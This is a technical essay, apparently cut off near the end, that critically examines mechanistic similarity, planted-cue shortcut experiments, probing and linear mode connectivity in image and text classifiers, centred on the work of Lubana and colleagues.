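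Extra information can rule out the unwanted descriptions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* reviews proofs that one can recover the latents if they follow suitable patterns over time, or if their distributions change with an observed variable, such as the person or country an example comes from. Restrictions on the generator can also be enough. These proofs typically don't determine the order or scale of the latents, but that is harmless here because overwriting a latent has the same effect regardless of its order or units, as long as one tries the same replacement values.

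Labels also supply extra information when a classifier is trained. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), a network that solves a classification task optimally can recover the latents up to a linear transformation, under certain assumptions about the data. But the change from red and green to brightness and tint is itself a linear transformation, so this result doesn't determine which pair to use as the latents, and the verdict depends on that choice.

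Despite the impossibility proof, a suitable method could still recover the latents without supervision in practice, because real data may have structure it can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found no reliable way to recover the latents, and the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

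None of this affects experiments in which the researchers build the attributes into the pictures, because they then know which variables they control. The definition also refers to a given set of interventions, so one can read every verdict as relative to that set. The light patches are then no paradox, because the two networks respond alike to changes in red or green and differently to changes in brightness or tint. On this reading, one can no longer call two networks mechanistically similar without specifying the interventions.

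### Unchanged loss and changed predictions

A network's loss can stay the same while many of its predictions change. Suppose a set of pictures shows animals and aircraft against grass, sky, sand or snow, with each background equally common and independent of the object. A network classifies every object correctly on the first three backgrounds but swaps the two labels on snow, so its accuracy is 75%.

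Randomising the background leaves the accuracy at 75%, because a quarter of the new backgrounds are snow. But a prediction changes whenever exactly one of the old and new backgrounds is snow, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 37.5%. With the error rate as the loss, the network is invariant to the background in the weak sense, even though the background determines whether its prediction is right.

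The same fault can make two different networks count as similar. Suppose the pictures also have four equally common kinds of lighting, one of them fog, independent of the object and the background. A second network ignores the background but reverses its answer in fog. Like the first network, it has 75% accuracy, and randomising the background or the lighting does not change this. The two networks therefore have the same invariance set, although one depends on the background and the other on the lighting, and they disagree on 37.5% of the pictures.

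Weak invariance also undermines the proposition about single tests even without biased samples. Suppose two independent attributes each equal 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is 1 if at least one of them is 1, while the network outputs 1 only if both are, so it is right half the time. Randomising either attribute alone leaves its accuracy at 50%, but randomising both lowers it to 37.5%. The attributes are independent and every combination of values occurs, so the assumptions that excluded the six redundant attributes don't exclude this case.

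The best defence of the definition is that all three of these networks are bad at their task. A prediction can change only if it is wrong before or after the intervention. If the error rate is e both times, at most a fraction 2e of the predictions can change, which is 50% for a network with 25% errors and 10% for one with 5%. The gap therefore nearly closes for the minimisers that Lubana and colleagues have in mind.

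### Repairs and what they cost

Testing attributes jointly deals with redundancy, but the number of tests grows quickly. Six attributes have 63 non-empty combinations, which is manageable, but 20 attributes have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Testing only up to pairs can still miss redundancy, since a network that takes the majority of five redundant attributes is unaffected until three of them are randomised. Mueller regards testing every combination of a network's components as intractable and suggests greedy search as a compromise, building up a combination one component at a time.

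One can save some tests by changing a large group of attributes together first and dividing the group only if the network fails. If a network makes no errors on the original pictures, and none when the attributes in the group take every possible combination of values, it must also be invariant to changing any smaller selection of them, because those combinations include the ones where the other attributes keep their original values. This method saves the most tests when the network ignores most of the attributes.

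Randomising each attribute alone, and then keeping each one intact while randomising the other five, distinguishes the two networks with 12 tests instead of 63. For example, the last row of the first table randomises everything except attribute 1. Network f is then right 75% of the time, compared with 50% when all six attributes are random, so attribute 1 evidently helps f. It does not help h.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend the equivalent for a network's internal components, which is to combine two procedures. They show that removing components one at a time from a normal run finds those that are all needed together, but can miss components when any one of them is enough. Restoring components one at a time to a corrupted run finds the second kind but can miss the first. Both procedures find components whose effects add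 up, so combining them recovers all three types with little extra computing.

Their analysis assumes that each group of components feeds directly into the output. In more complicated arrangements, both tests can miss an attribute that the network uses. For example, a network might take nine attributes that all match the label and divide them into three groups of three. Each group votes "cow" if an odd number of its attributes indicate "cow", and the majority of the three votes decides. Randomising one attribute makes one vote random, but the other two still decide the outcome. Keeping one attribute and randomising the rest makes all three votes random. Both tests therefore suggest that the attribute is irrelevant, although this contrived network uses all nine.

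Joint tests cannot solve the problem with the light patches, because randomising red and green together reduces both networks to 50%. The remedy there is for researchers to state which latents they used and why. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask for this in interpretability research generally. They want researchers to name the quantity being estimated, the interventions allowed, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. For instance, they point out that if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the available examples, no analysis of those examples can separate the two.

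The statement should also include the replacement values. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zero was an unusual value for these neurons, while the activations from other questions were not. Averaging over the values that an attribute can normally take, as Lubana and colleagues do, partly protects against effects caused by unusual values.

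Stating the list requires no computation, but it makes the verdict conditional on that list, so two teams with different lists can reach opposite conclusions about the same networks and both be right. A team could also choose a list that favours the answer it wants. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this risk for explanations of networks, and recommends only that researchers report their choice so that readers can judge it.

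It also proves that asking more questions of a network can only reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them exactly. Invariance sets behave similarly. Adding interventions to the list can turn "similar" into "dissimilar" but never the reverse, so a finding of dissimilarity is safer. For the light patches, one could test red, green, brightness and tint, and the networks would come out as dissimilar. But these four variables are not independent, so the argument for testing each one separately no longer applies.

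An experimenter can fix the gap between loss and predictions by comparing the network's prediction on each picture with its prediction on the altered copy. This needs no labels and hardly any more computing than measuring the loss, but it requires matched pairs, which a separately collected set of photographs with new backgrounds cannot provide. It is also more sensitive to poor editing, since a visible seam around a pasted cow may change some predictions even if the network ignores backgrounds. Almost any edit will change a few predictions near the boundary between two labels, so the experimenter still has to decide how many changes to tolerate.

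## Experiments with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues tested their definition on cues they had planted in ordinary photographs, which avoids the dispute over latent variables. A cue is an extra attribute that predicts the label. They could add, remove or scramble it without changing the rest of the photograph.

### Three datasets and four test sets

For their first dataset, Lubana and colleagues added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture, in a position that identifies the picture's class. CIFAR-100 has 100 numbered classes, so the boxes in the second dataset also vary in colour. The colour indicates the first digit of the class number and the position indicates the second. The third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 picture to one from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. Each CIFAR-10 class is paired with a different class of clothing.

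In the main experiments, between 60% and 90% of the training pictures contain the cue. A network can classify the rest only from the photograph. After training, Lubana and colleagues tested each network on four versions of the test set. The table shows the expected accuracy of two idealised networks on CIFAR-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time. One network uses only the photograph and classifies 75% of the pictures correctly, and the other uses only the box that serves as the cue.

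| Test set | Change to the pictures | Uses only the photograph | Uses only the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | No box | 75% | 10% |
| Cue | Box in the position for the class | 75% | 100% |
| Random cue | Box in a random position | 75% | 10% |
| Random image | A random photograph, with the original box and label | 10% | 100% |

Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on 2,500 clean pictures (those without a cue), and it showed the first pattern almost exactly. It scored 47.5% with no cue, 47.4% with the cue, 47.5% with a random cue and 9.7% with a random image. As expected, the network ignores the box, because its training pictures contained none.

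Comparing a network's accuracy with the cue and with a random cue shows more about whether it uses the cue than comparing its accuracy with and without the cue. On Dominoes, the network trained from scratch on clean pictures scored 48.5% with no clothing in the picture, 31% with the clothing, and 31% with random clothing. The clothing therefore lowers the network's accuracy, but the network does not use the information in it.

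The random-image test is less specific because it replaces the object's shape, its texture and the background all at once. Two networks that both depend on the photograph according to this test might still differ in whether they use shape or background.

### Fine-tuning on clean pictures

The four test sets are most useful for networks whose training favored using both the cue and the photograph. Lubana and colleagues first trained networks on 47,500 pictures, some with cues, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the 2,500 clean pictures. This experiment tests whether a little clean data stops a network from relying on a shortcut, as people often hope.

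They tried several standard methods. Plain fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Its learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, starts at either 0.001 (small) or 0.01 (medium). Last-layer retraining replaces the final layer with a random one and trains only that layer. Linear probing then fine-tuning does the same, then adjusts the whole network. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

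| Method | Training pictures with cue | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 60% | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 60% | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 60% | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60% | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 90% | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
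| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 90% | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90% | 59.3 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 90% | 59.7 | 56.6 | 19.8 | 37.8 |

The network in the first row can classify photographs well, getting 75.8% right without the box. But when the box and the photograph disagree, its answer nearly always matches the box. This is an example of preemption produced by training, with the photograph as the backup. With the box in place, randomising the photograph lowers accuracy by less than 9 points, so someone who ran only that test might conclude that the network had barely learned to classify photographs.

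None of these methods removed the reliance on the box. One likely reason is that the clean pictures contain no boxes, so the loss on them is the same whether or not the network would follow a box. Lubana and colleagues report that a large learning rate does produce the desired invariance, but often with poor accuracy on clean pictures, because it comes close to training from scratch. Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which depends on the geometry of the weights, did much better.

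Surprisingly, at the medium rate, the fine-tuned network relied less on the cue when the cue had appeared more often in the first round of training. As the share of pictures with cues rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy with a random cue rose from 23.6% to 49.6%. This may be because a network trained mostly on pictures with cues learns less about photographs, so fine-tuning has to change it more. Lubana and colleagues give this kind of explanation for the extreme case, where every training picture has a cue and the network learns to ignore the photograph entirely.

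The last row shows why only adding and removing a cue is a poor test. The network scored 59.7% without the box and 56.6% with it, which looks almost like invariance, but a random box reduced its accuracy to 19.8%. On Dominoes, the same method gave 61.2% without the clothing, 60.8% with it, and 31.2% when the clothing was random. The extra picture probably hurt accuracy about as much as its information helped.

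### Similar by definition, different by degree

At 90% cue data, the two plainly fine-tuned networks behave very differently. Randomising the cue lowers the small-rate network's accuracy by 82.6 points, and randomising the image lowers it by 7.2. The same changes lower the medium-rate network's accuracy by 45.8 and 48.8 points. Under a strict reading of the definition, neither network is invariant to the cue or to the image, so both invariance sets are empty and the two networks count as mechanistically similar.

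Ignoring small changes doesn't really solve this. If one disregards any fall of less than 10 points, the small-rate network becomes invariant to the image and the verdict changes to "dissimilar". With a limit of 5 points, they are similar again. The verdict turns on whether 7.2 points is a lot, although the more striking difference is that the cue matters nearly twice as much to one network as to the other. (These are falls in accuracy, whereas the definition uses loss. Lubana and colleagues mostly report accuracy because loss has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to plot for altered pictures.)

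A simple calculation gives a more useful description. Suppose that whenever the box and the photograph disagree, one of them decides the answer alone, and let w be the share of pictures that the photograph decides. For the small-rate network, the photograph gives the right answer 64.7% of the time and a random box gives it 10% of the time, so accuracy with a random cue should be

0.647w + 0.10(1 − w) = 0.153

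This gives w ≈ 0.10. The random-image test supplies a second estimate. There the box always indicates the label, and a random photograph does so 10% of the time:

(1 − w) + 0.10w = 0.907

Again w ≈ 0.10, so the box determines the answer in about nine conflicts in ten. For the medium-rate network, the same two equations give 0.69 and 0.59, so the photograph determines the answer in most conflicts. But the calculation also predicts that this network would get only about 79% right when the box and photograph agree, and it got 95.4%. The network must often combine the two, perhaps by relying on the box where the photograph is unclear.

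The loss ratio that Fisher and colleagues use would also separate these networks, and so would the difference between the two losses, which *Variable Importance Clouds* allows as an alternative. If the loss is the error rate, the differences are the falls given above. Scrambling the cue multiplies the small-rate network's errors by 40 and the medium-rate network's by 11, but part of that gap is only because the small-rate network made fewer errors to begin with (2.1% against 4.6%). When networks are nearly perfect on their training distribution, a tiny difference in starting loss can change the ratio greatly, so the difference between the losses is the safer choice.

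One should also scramble the cue without holding the photograph fixed in the calculation. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional measure of reliance, sensible for many purposes, which counts only the information in a variable that the other variables do not supply. But if the cue always matches the class and the photograph already determines the class, the cue adds no information, and the conditional measure would show no reliance even for a network that used only the cue.

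Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured reliance with a single score in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data from two latent variables, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, and the sign of each indicates one of two classes. They then ran each trained network on 900 inputs spread over an even grid of values of the two features. The reliance score is how closely the network's answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. It is +1 if the answers depend only on the shortcut, −1 if they depend only on the core feature, and 0 if they depend equally on both. The grid includes every combination of the two signs, so neither feature predicts the other, which avoids the problem that redundant attributes cause for single tests.

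If both features carry information about the label, even the best possible classifier uses both, so a positive score doesn't always indicate a fault. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the optimal classifier's reliance and call the result the shortcut bias, which was 0.53 in one of their examples. This correction shows whether a network relies on a shortcut too much. Lubana and colleagues' definition is about whether two networks are alike, and for that one can compare the uncorrected scores.

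### Why the cue wins

Planted-cue experiments depend on networks learning the cue. Lubana and colleagues deliberately made their cues easy to detect because networks tend to learn simple attributes over complex ones that predict the label equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias.

The test used a small synthetic problem with two attributes, each a single number that determines the class. For the simple attribute, of complexity 0, one class has low values and the other has high values, so a single threshold separates them. For the attribute of complexity 4, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four thresholds. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and were trained on 50,000 examples, each a list of 128 numbers that were mostly noise.

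When both attributes predicted the class, the networks relied on the simple one. Randomising it increased the loss by about 19 times its original value, while randomising the complex attribute left the loss unchanged to the precision reported. The complex attribute was not too difficult for this design, because a network trained when only that attribute was predictive did learn to use it.

How easily a network learns an attribute depends only partly on its simplicity, as measured by counting thresholds. Hermann and colleagues made one feature more "available" than another by multiplying it by a constant, which changes neither its shape nor how well it predicts the label. When a shortcut feature was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was right less often. Adding layers increased this bias, and linear models, which have no nonlinear functions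 between their layers, showed relatively little of it. In another experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the class less reliably. Backgrounds in photographs usually cover more pixels than the objects do, which may be one reason classifiers use backgrounds.

Simplicity bias also limits what experiments with planted cues can show. Randomising the complex attribute shows that the network does not depend on it while the simple one is present, but the network might still have learned it as a backup. In the experiment with boxes, removing the box showed that the network trained with 60% cue data had also learned to classify the photographs. In the synthetic test, Lubana and colleagues randomised the attributes but did not remove them, so a misleading simple attribute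 could have overridden a complex one that the network was able to use.

### Decodable and used

A common way to look for unused knowledge in a network is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations of one layer while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe can predict an attribute, the attribute is decodable from that layer. The network may not use the attribute, however, and planted features make it possible to check whether it does.

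In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) planted two features in inputs of 32 binary numbers. Half of the numbers carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a difficult one that requires an exclusive-or. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature matched it between 50% (chance) and 100% of the time, depending on the training set. To measure how much each network used each feature, they tested it on data where only one of the two still predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, which made it less reliable than the difficult one.

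Probes on the last hidden layer, by contrast, recovered the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was useless for the task. They recovered the difficult feature reliably only when the tests showed that the network was using it. Decoding can therefore be quite informative about attributes that are hard to compute. It is much less informative about simple ones, because they can remain decodable through the layers of an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier with random weights.

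Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help it choose an answer. A probe still recovered tense from the sentence representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained vectors that represented the words. For the same kind of network trained on the full training set, replacing these vectors with random starting values reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

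That experiment shows that the network did not need tense during training, but it does not quite show that tense has no effect on its answers. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might respond oddly to the present tense. Finding out requires an invariance test, which means changing the tense of the test sentences and seeing whether the answers change.

The reason probes and invariance tests can disagree is visible in a network with two neurons in its last hidden layer. One neuron's activation is 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a plane's. The other's is 1 for grass and 0 for sky. The output score for "cow" is

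score = 1 × shape neuron + 0 × background neuron

A probe can read the background perfectly from the second neuron, but changing the background never changes the score, because the network multiplies that neuron by zero. The probe uses its own weights, whereas an invariance test runs the whole network with its existing weights. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that, for some representations, a readout can recover a variable even though setting that variable to different values does not change the distribution of the classifier's answers.

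A network can also use information that is not easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. A transformer keeps a separate vector, called a token, for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens on the objects changed the prediction, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction. A probe at a single layer can therefore miss information that the network uses there, or find information that no longer affects the prediction. An invariance test doesn't require choosing a layer, but it also doesn't show where in the network the attribute has its effect.

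How strongly a layer represents an attribute also doesn't show how much the network's outputs depend on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss the same experiments in *Representation biases* and report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, while the hard one accounted for only about 5%. Yet the hard feature was no less important to the outputs. Moving the activations along its direction changed the output for that feature without affecting the output for the easy one, and this took a smaller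 move than changing the easy feature's output did.

Networks trained on both features had representations very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. An invariance test would still separate the first two groups, because altering one of the four inputs that determine the hard feature changes an answer of a network trained on both features but should not affect a network trained only on the easy one.

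In networks trained on real rather than synthetic data, whether a decodable attribute is also used varies by attribute. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) examined networks trained on electrical recordings of the brain, in 15 combinations of dataset and model. Almost every feature of the signal was decodable in most combinations. To test use, the researchers erased each decodable feature from the layer where it was easiest to decode and measured the loss of performance. Features describing the signal's frequencies were widely decodable and the most consistently used. For other decodable features, erasure did not measurably reduce performance in some combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar finding in brains, where the category of an object was decodable across much of the human visual system but only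 some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

Information that a network does not use can still affect how it behaves after more training. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers the ability to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a network could keep counting the old letter and add a constant. Fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. A linear probe could still recover the original answers after the network had stopped giving them. Removing a few weights or neurons, or briefly training on the old task, restored the old behaviour. An invariance test correctly describes the fine-tuned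 network's current behaviour, but two networks could pass it equally well and require very different amounts of further training to restore a shortcut.

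## Does shared invariance show in the networks' weights?

The definition of mechanistic similarity doesn't involve a network's weights, although the amount of training needed to restore a shortcut depends on them. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless found that invariances and weights are related. When two of their networks depended on different attributes, the loss rose along the straight line between the networks' weights. If this holds generally, it is a good argument for the definition, because there is no obvious reason why a network's responses to altered pictures should predict the shape of the loss on unaltered ones.

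### Paths between two networks

A network with a million weights is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Every point on a path between two networks of the same design is another network with its own loss. Researchers call the low-loss solutions that training finds "modes". Two modes are connected along a path if the loss on it never exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. If the loss does exceed that average, the path has a loss barrier, whose height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds it.

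The simplest path is the straight line

(1 − t)θ1 + tθ2, with t running from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly mode connected if there is no loss barrier on the straight path between their weights. Halfway along this path, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two networks.

Two networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them just because their neurons are numbered differently. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons with weights 1 and −1, and adds their outputs to compute the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the network's output the same. Averaging the weights of the two versions makes both weights 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

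Reordering the neurons of one network before drawing the line can avoid such false barriers. The result is called a permuted linear path. Lubana and colleagues chose the order by activation matching, which works layer by layer, pairing the neurons in the two networks that respond most similarly to the same pictures. Finding the best reordering of a whole network is computationally infeasible, so this method can miss one that would remove the barrier.

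A quadratic path bends towards a third set of weights, θ12:

(1 − t)²θ1 + 2t(1 − t)θ12 + t²θ2

Training adjusts θ12 so that the loss is low at points sampled along the curve. The path therefore has as many trainable parameters as an entire network, and its loss may be low only on the dataset used to find it.

Lubana and colleagues extend this idea to counterfactual images in their Definition 5. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if they are mode connected along it on every dataset that a unit intervention produces. The aim is to move from one network to the other without ever changing which attributes the network uses.

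The wording doesn't quite achieve this. It requires both networks to have nearly zero loss on every counterfactual dataset, but a network that relies on an object's shape can't achieve that when the shape is random. Without that requirement, the definition is too weak. If the loss on pictures with random backgrounds rises steadily from 0 at one end of the path to 2 at the other, it never exceeds the weighted average of the ends, so the path would qualify even though only one of the networks ignores the background. The definition would express the intended idea if it required the loss on each counterfactual dataset to stay about the same along the whole path.

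### Straight and curved paths in the planted-cue experiments

A low-loss path connects almost any two networks that fit the data. Lubana and colleagues derive this from a theorem by Simsek and others that all zero-loss solutions form one connected set if every layer has at least one more neuron than it needs and the activation function meets some conditions. The proof doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so such a path exists even between a network that uses shape and one that uses background. But the proof doesn't show how complicated the path has to be.

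"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" tests this by training some ResNet-18 and VGG-13 image classifiers on images with planted cues and others on images without them. Only the networks trained with cues depended on them. Quadratic paths connected these dissimilar networks without a loss barrier on the kind of data used to find the path, but straight paths had barriers even after permuting the networks' neurons. Networks along the quadratic paths responded differently to the counterfactual test sets, so the paths did not connect the networks mechanistically.

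They also fine-tuned networks trained on pictures with cues, using 100 passes through pictures without cues. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on pictures with cues and still followed the cue. With a large rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one became invariant to the cue. When the original network had seen only pictures with cues, and so had learned to ignore the photographs, a barrier appeared even at a small rate.

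The agreement between barriers and invariances is impressive, but a small learning rate may explain the fine-tuning results more simply. It moves the weights only a short distance, so the fine-tuned network will probably behave as before and have no barrier between it and the original. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections typically occur between networks that shared the early part of their training, or that researchers have aligned by permutation. A fine-tuned network shares all of the original's training.

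### Which claim the fine-tuning result needs

The literature often confuses two claims about how similarity relates to connection. In the table, "connected" means linearly connected after allowing for architectural symmetries. These are changes to the weights, such as renumbering neurons, that leave the network's function unchanged.

| Claim | The same claim reversed and negated | Theoretical status |
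|---|---|---|
| Similar networks are connected | Unconnected networks are dissimilar | Conjecture 1, unproved |
| Connected networks are similar | Dissimilar networks are unconnected | Theorem 1, for one kind of small network and attributes of different complexity |

Lubana and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on clean data may not stop a network from relying on a spurious attribute, because fine-tuned networks usually remain linearly connected to the original. They present this as a consequence of Conjecture 1. But the inference requires that connected networks be similar, and Conjecture 1 cannot support that claim because it is only about unconnected networks.

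The logic is correct in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022), which states that linearly connected modes are mechanistically similar and bases its conclusion about fine-tuning on that. Later accounts have repeated the confusion. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) infers that simple fine-tuning may be insufficient from the claim that unconnected networks are dissimilar. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits Lubana and colleagues with proving that claim, but they proved only that certain dissimilar networks are unconnected.

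The mistake is harmless for the networks in the experiments, because the test sets showed directly that they still followed the cue after fine-tuning. It matters when someone infers from a low barrier alone that a network has kept a shortcut.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 applies to networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and output the average of those neurons' activations. The data contain several attributes that each predict the label perfectly but can differ in complexity, as in the synthetic test of simplicity bias. If two networks fit the data perfectly but use attributes of different complexity, renumbering neurons cannot make the networks linearly connected.

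The main step is to show that in two connected networks, matching neurons must be active on the same inputs. Lubana and colleagues do this with derivatives, but there is a shorter argument. For a given input, let a and b be the weighted sums that a neuron computes in the two networks. On the straight path, its sum is (1 − t)a + tb. Because the graph of ReLU bends upwards,

ReLU((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)ReLU(a) + t·ReLU(b)

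and the left side is strictly smaller if a and b have opposite signs. Averaged over all the neurons, the right side is the correct output, since both networks are correct. So if even one neuron is on in one network and off in the other, the output between them is too low and the loss rises.

The remaining step is to show that networks using attributes of different complexity cannot have matching neurons. The proof assumes that each neuron in a network relying on an attribute of complexity K is active with probability 1/(2K), so different complexities give different probabilities. This step is weak because it treats all neurons alike and because the formula divides by zero for the simplest attribute, where K is 0.

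The conclusion still seems right for the attributes that Lubana and colleagues tested, which had complexity 0 and 4. They report that in networks using the simple attribute, every neuron is always active. This cannot be true of a network using the complex attribute, because its output would then be a linear function of the input, which cannot separate classes that alternate across five bands. In their tests, networks were linearly connected, after permutation where necessary, when they used the same attribute but not when they used different ones.

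The argument also relies on the network averaging its neurons with equal positive weights. In an ordinary network, some output weights are negative, so a shortfall in one neuron can cancel a shortfall in another.

### Exceptions to both claims

Attributes of equal complexity are an exception to the claim that connected networks are similar, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a plane's, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sky. One network outputs s and another outputs b. Every network on the straight line between them outputs

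(1 − t)s + tb

In the training pictures, s and b are always equal, so this is always the correct answer. The networks are connected even though they use different attributes.

Lubana and colleagues consider this exception practically irrelevant. They argue that networks tend to learn to use all attributes of the same complexity, so a network trained on these pictures would already use both shape and background. But then it would output something like s/2 + b/2, while a network trained where only the shape predicts the label would output s. These two networks are also linearly connected on the original pictures, and only the second ignores the background. Fine-tuning could therefore remove this shortcut without crossing a barrier. Lubana and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can work when the desired attribute is about as complex as the spurious one, though they warn that the network may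 just learn to use another spurious attribute.

Conjecture 1 has exceptions too, if it is meant to cover every low-loss network. Suppose s is now 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a plane's, while b is still +1 for grass and −1 for sky. Two small networks each add up the outputs of two neurons:

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Split | ReLU(s + b − 1) | ReLU(s − b − 1) |
| Unsplit | ReLU(s/2) | ReLU(s/2) |

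The split network has one neuron for cows on grass and another for cows in the sky. Both networks output 1 for every cow and 0 for every plane, whatever the background, so their invariance sets are identical and the networks are mechanistically similar. But halfway between their weights, the neurons compute ReLU(3s/4 + b/2 − 1/2) and ReLU(3s/4 − b/2 − 1/2), and the output for a cow is only 3/4, so there is a barrier between the networks. Renumbering the neurons doesn't remove it, because the unsplit network's two neurons are identical.

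This example doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces such pairs. Lubana and colleagues focus on solutions that gradient descent finds, and whether the conjecture holds for those solutions is an empirical question.

### Fine-tuning across a barrier

If unconnected networks are dissimilar, one might change which attributes a network uses by moving its weights to the other side of a barrier. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning, and here Conjecture 1 is the claim that one needs. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

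- The classification loss on a small set of clean pictures, as in plain fine-tuning.
- A barrier loss, which picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on pictures with cues, and penalises any difference from 1. The target keeps the loss from growing without limit.
- An invariance loss, which compares the average representation of each class in the next-to-last layer for pictures with cues and for clean pictures, and penalises the squared distance between them.

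The table gives accuracies in per cent for the full method and for versions that each omit one of its terms. The percentages in the first column are the share of the original training pictures that contained a cue.

| Data | Method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Full | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Full | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |
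| CIFAR-100, 90% | No barrier loss | 26.5 | 99.1 | 13.5 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | No invariance loss | 24.7 | 69.2 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Dominoes, 80% | Full | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |
| Dominoes, 80% | No barrier loss | 74.5 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| Dominoes, 80% | No invariance loss | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.92 |

On CIFAR-10, the full method nearly removed the reliance on the box that plain fine-tuning had left in place. It worked much less well on CIFAR-100 with 90% cue data, where the box still raised accuracy from 28.5% to 72.9%. Even when the photograph was unrelated to the class indicated by the box, the network chose that class 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

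Without the barrier loss, the CIFAR-100 network followed the box much more. Removing the loss had less effect on CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data. There, the network still scored 69.3% with a random cue, although it also used correct cues, scoring 93% with them.

Without the invariance loss, the Dominoes network did badly whenever clothing appeared in the picture. Random clothing reduced accuracy almost as much as the correct clothing did, so most of the drop probably came from the extra picture itself. Lubana and colleagues instead explain such results by saying that the network can learn to answer against the cue.

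They regard the method's success as further support for Conjecture 1, but the support is weak. The barrier loss also samples points close to the fine-tuned network, so it directly discourages the network from doing well on pictures with cues, whether or not there is a barrier. The loss also measures the barrier only along the unpermuted line, so a network could satisfy it by renumbering its neurons, as in the absolute-value example, without changing a single prediction. Fine-tuning probably doesn't renumber neurons this way in practice, but the possibility means that creating a barrier doesn't guarantee a change in invariances.

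### Barriers between text classifiers

The barriers described so far separate networks with different training data. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between text classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They used the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also fine-tuned 100 copies to recognise duplicate questions and 48 to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

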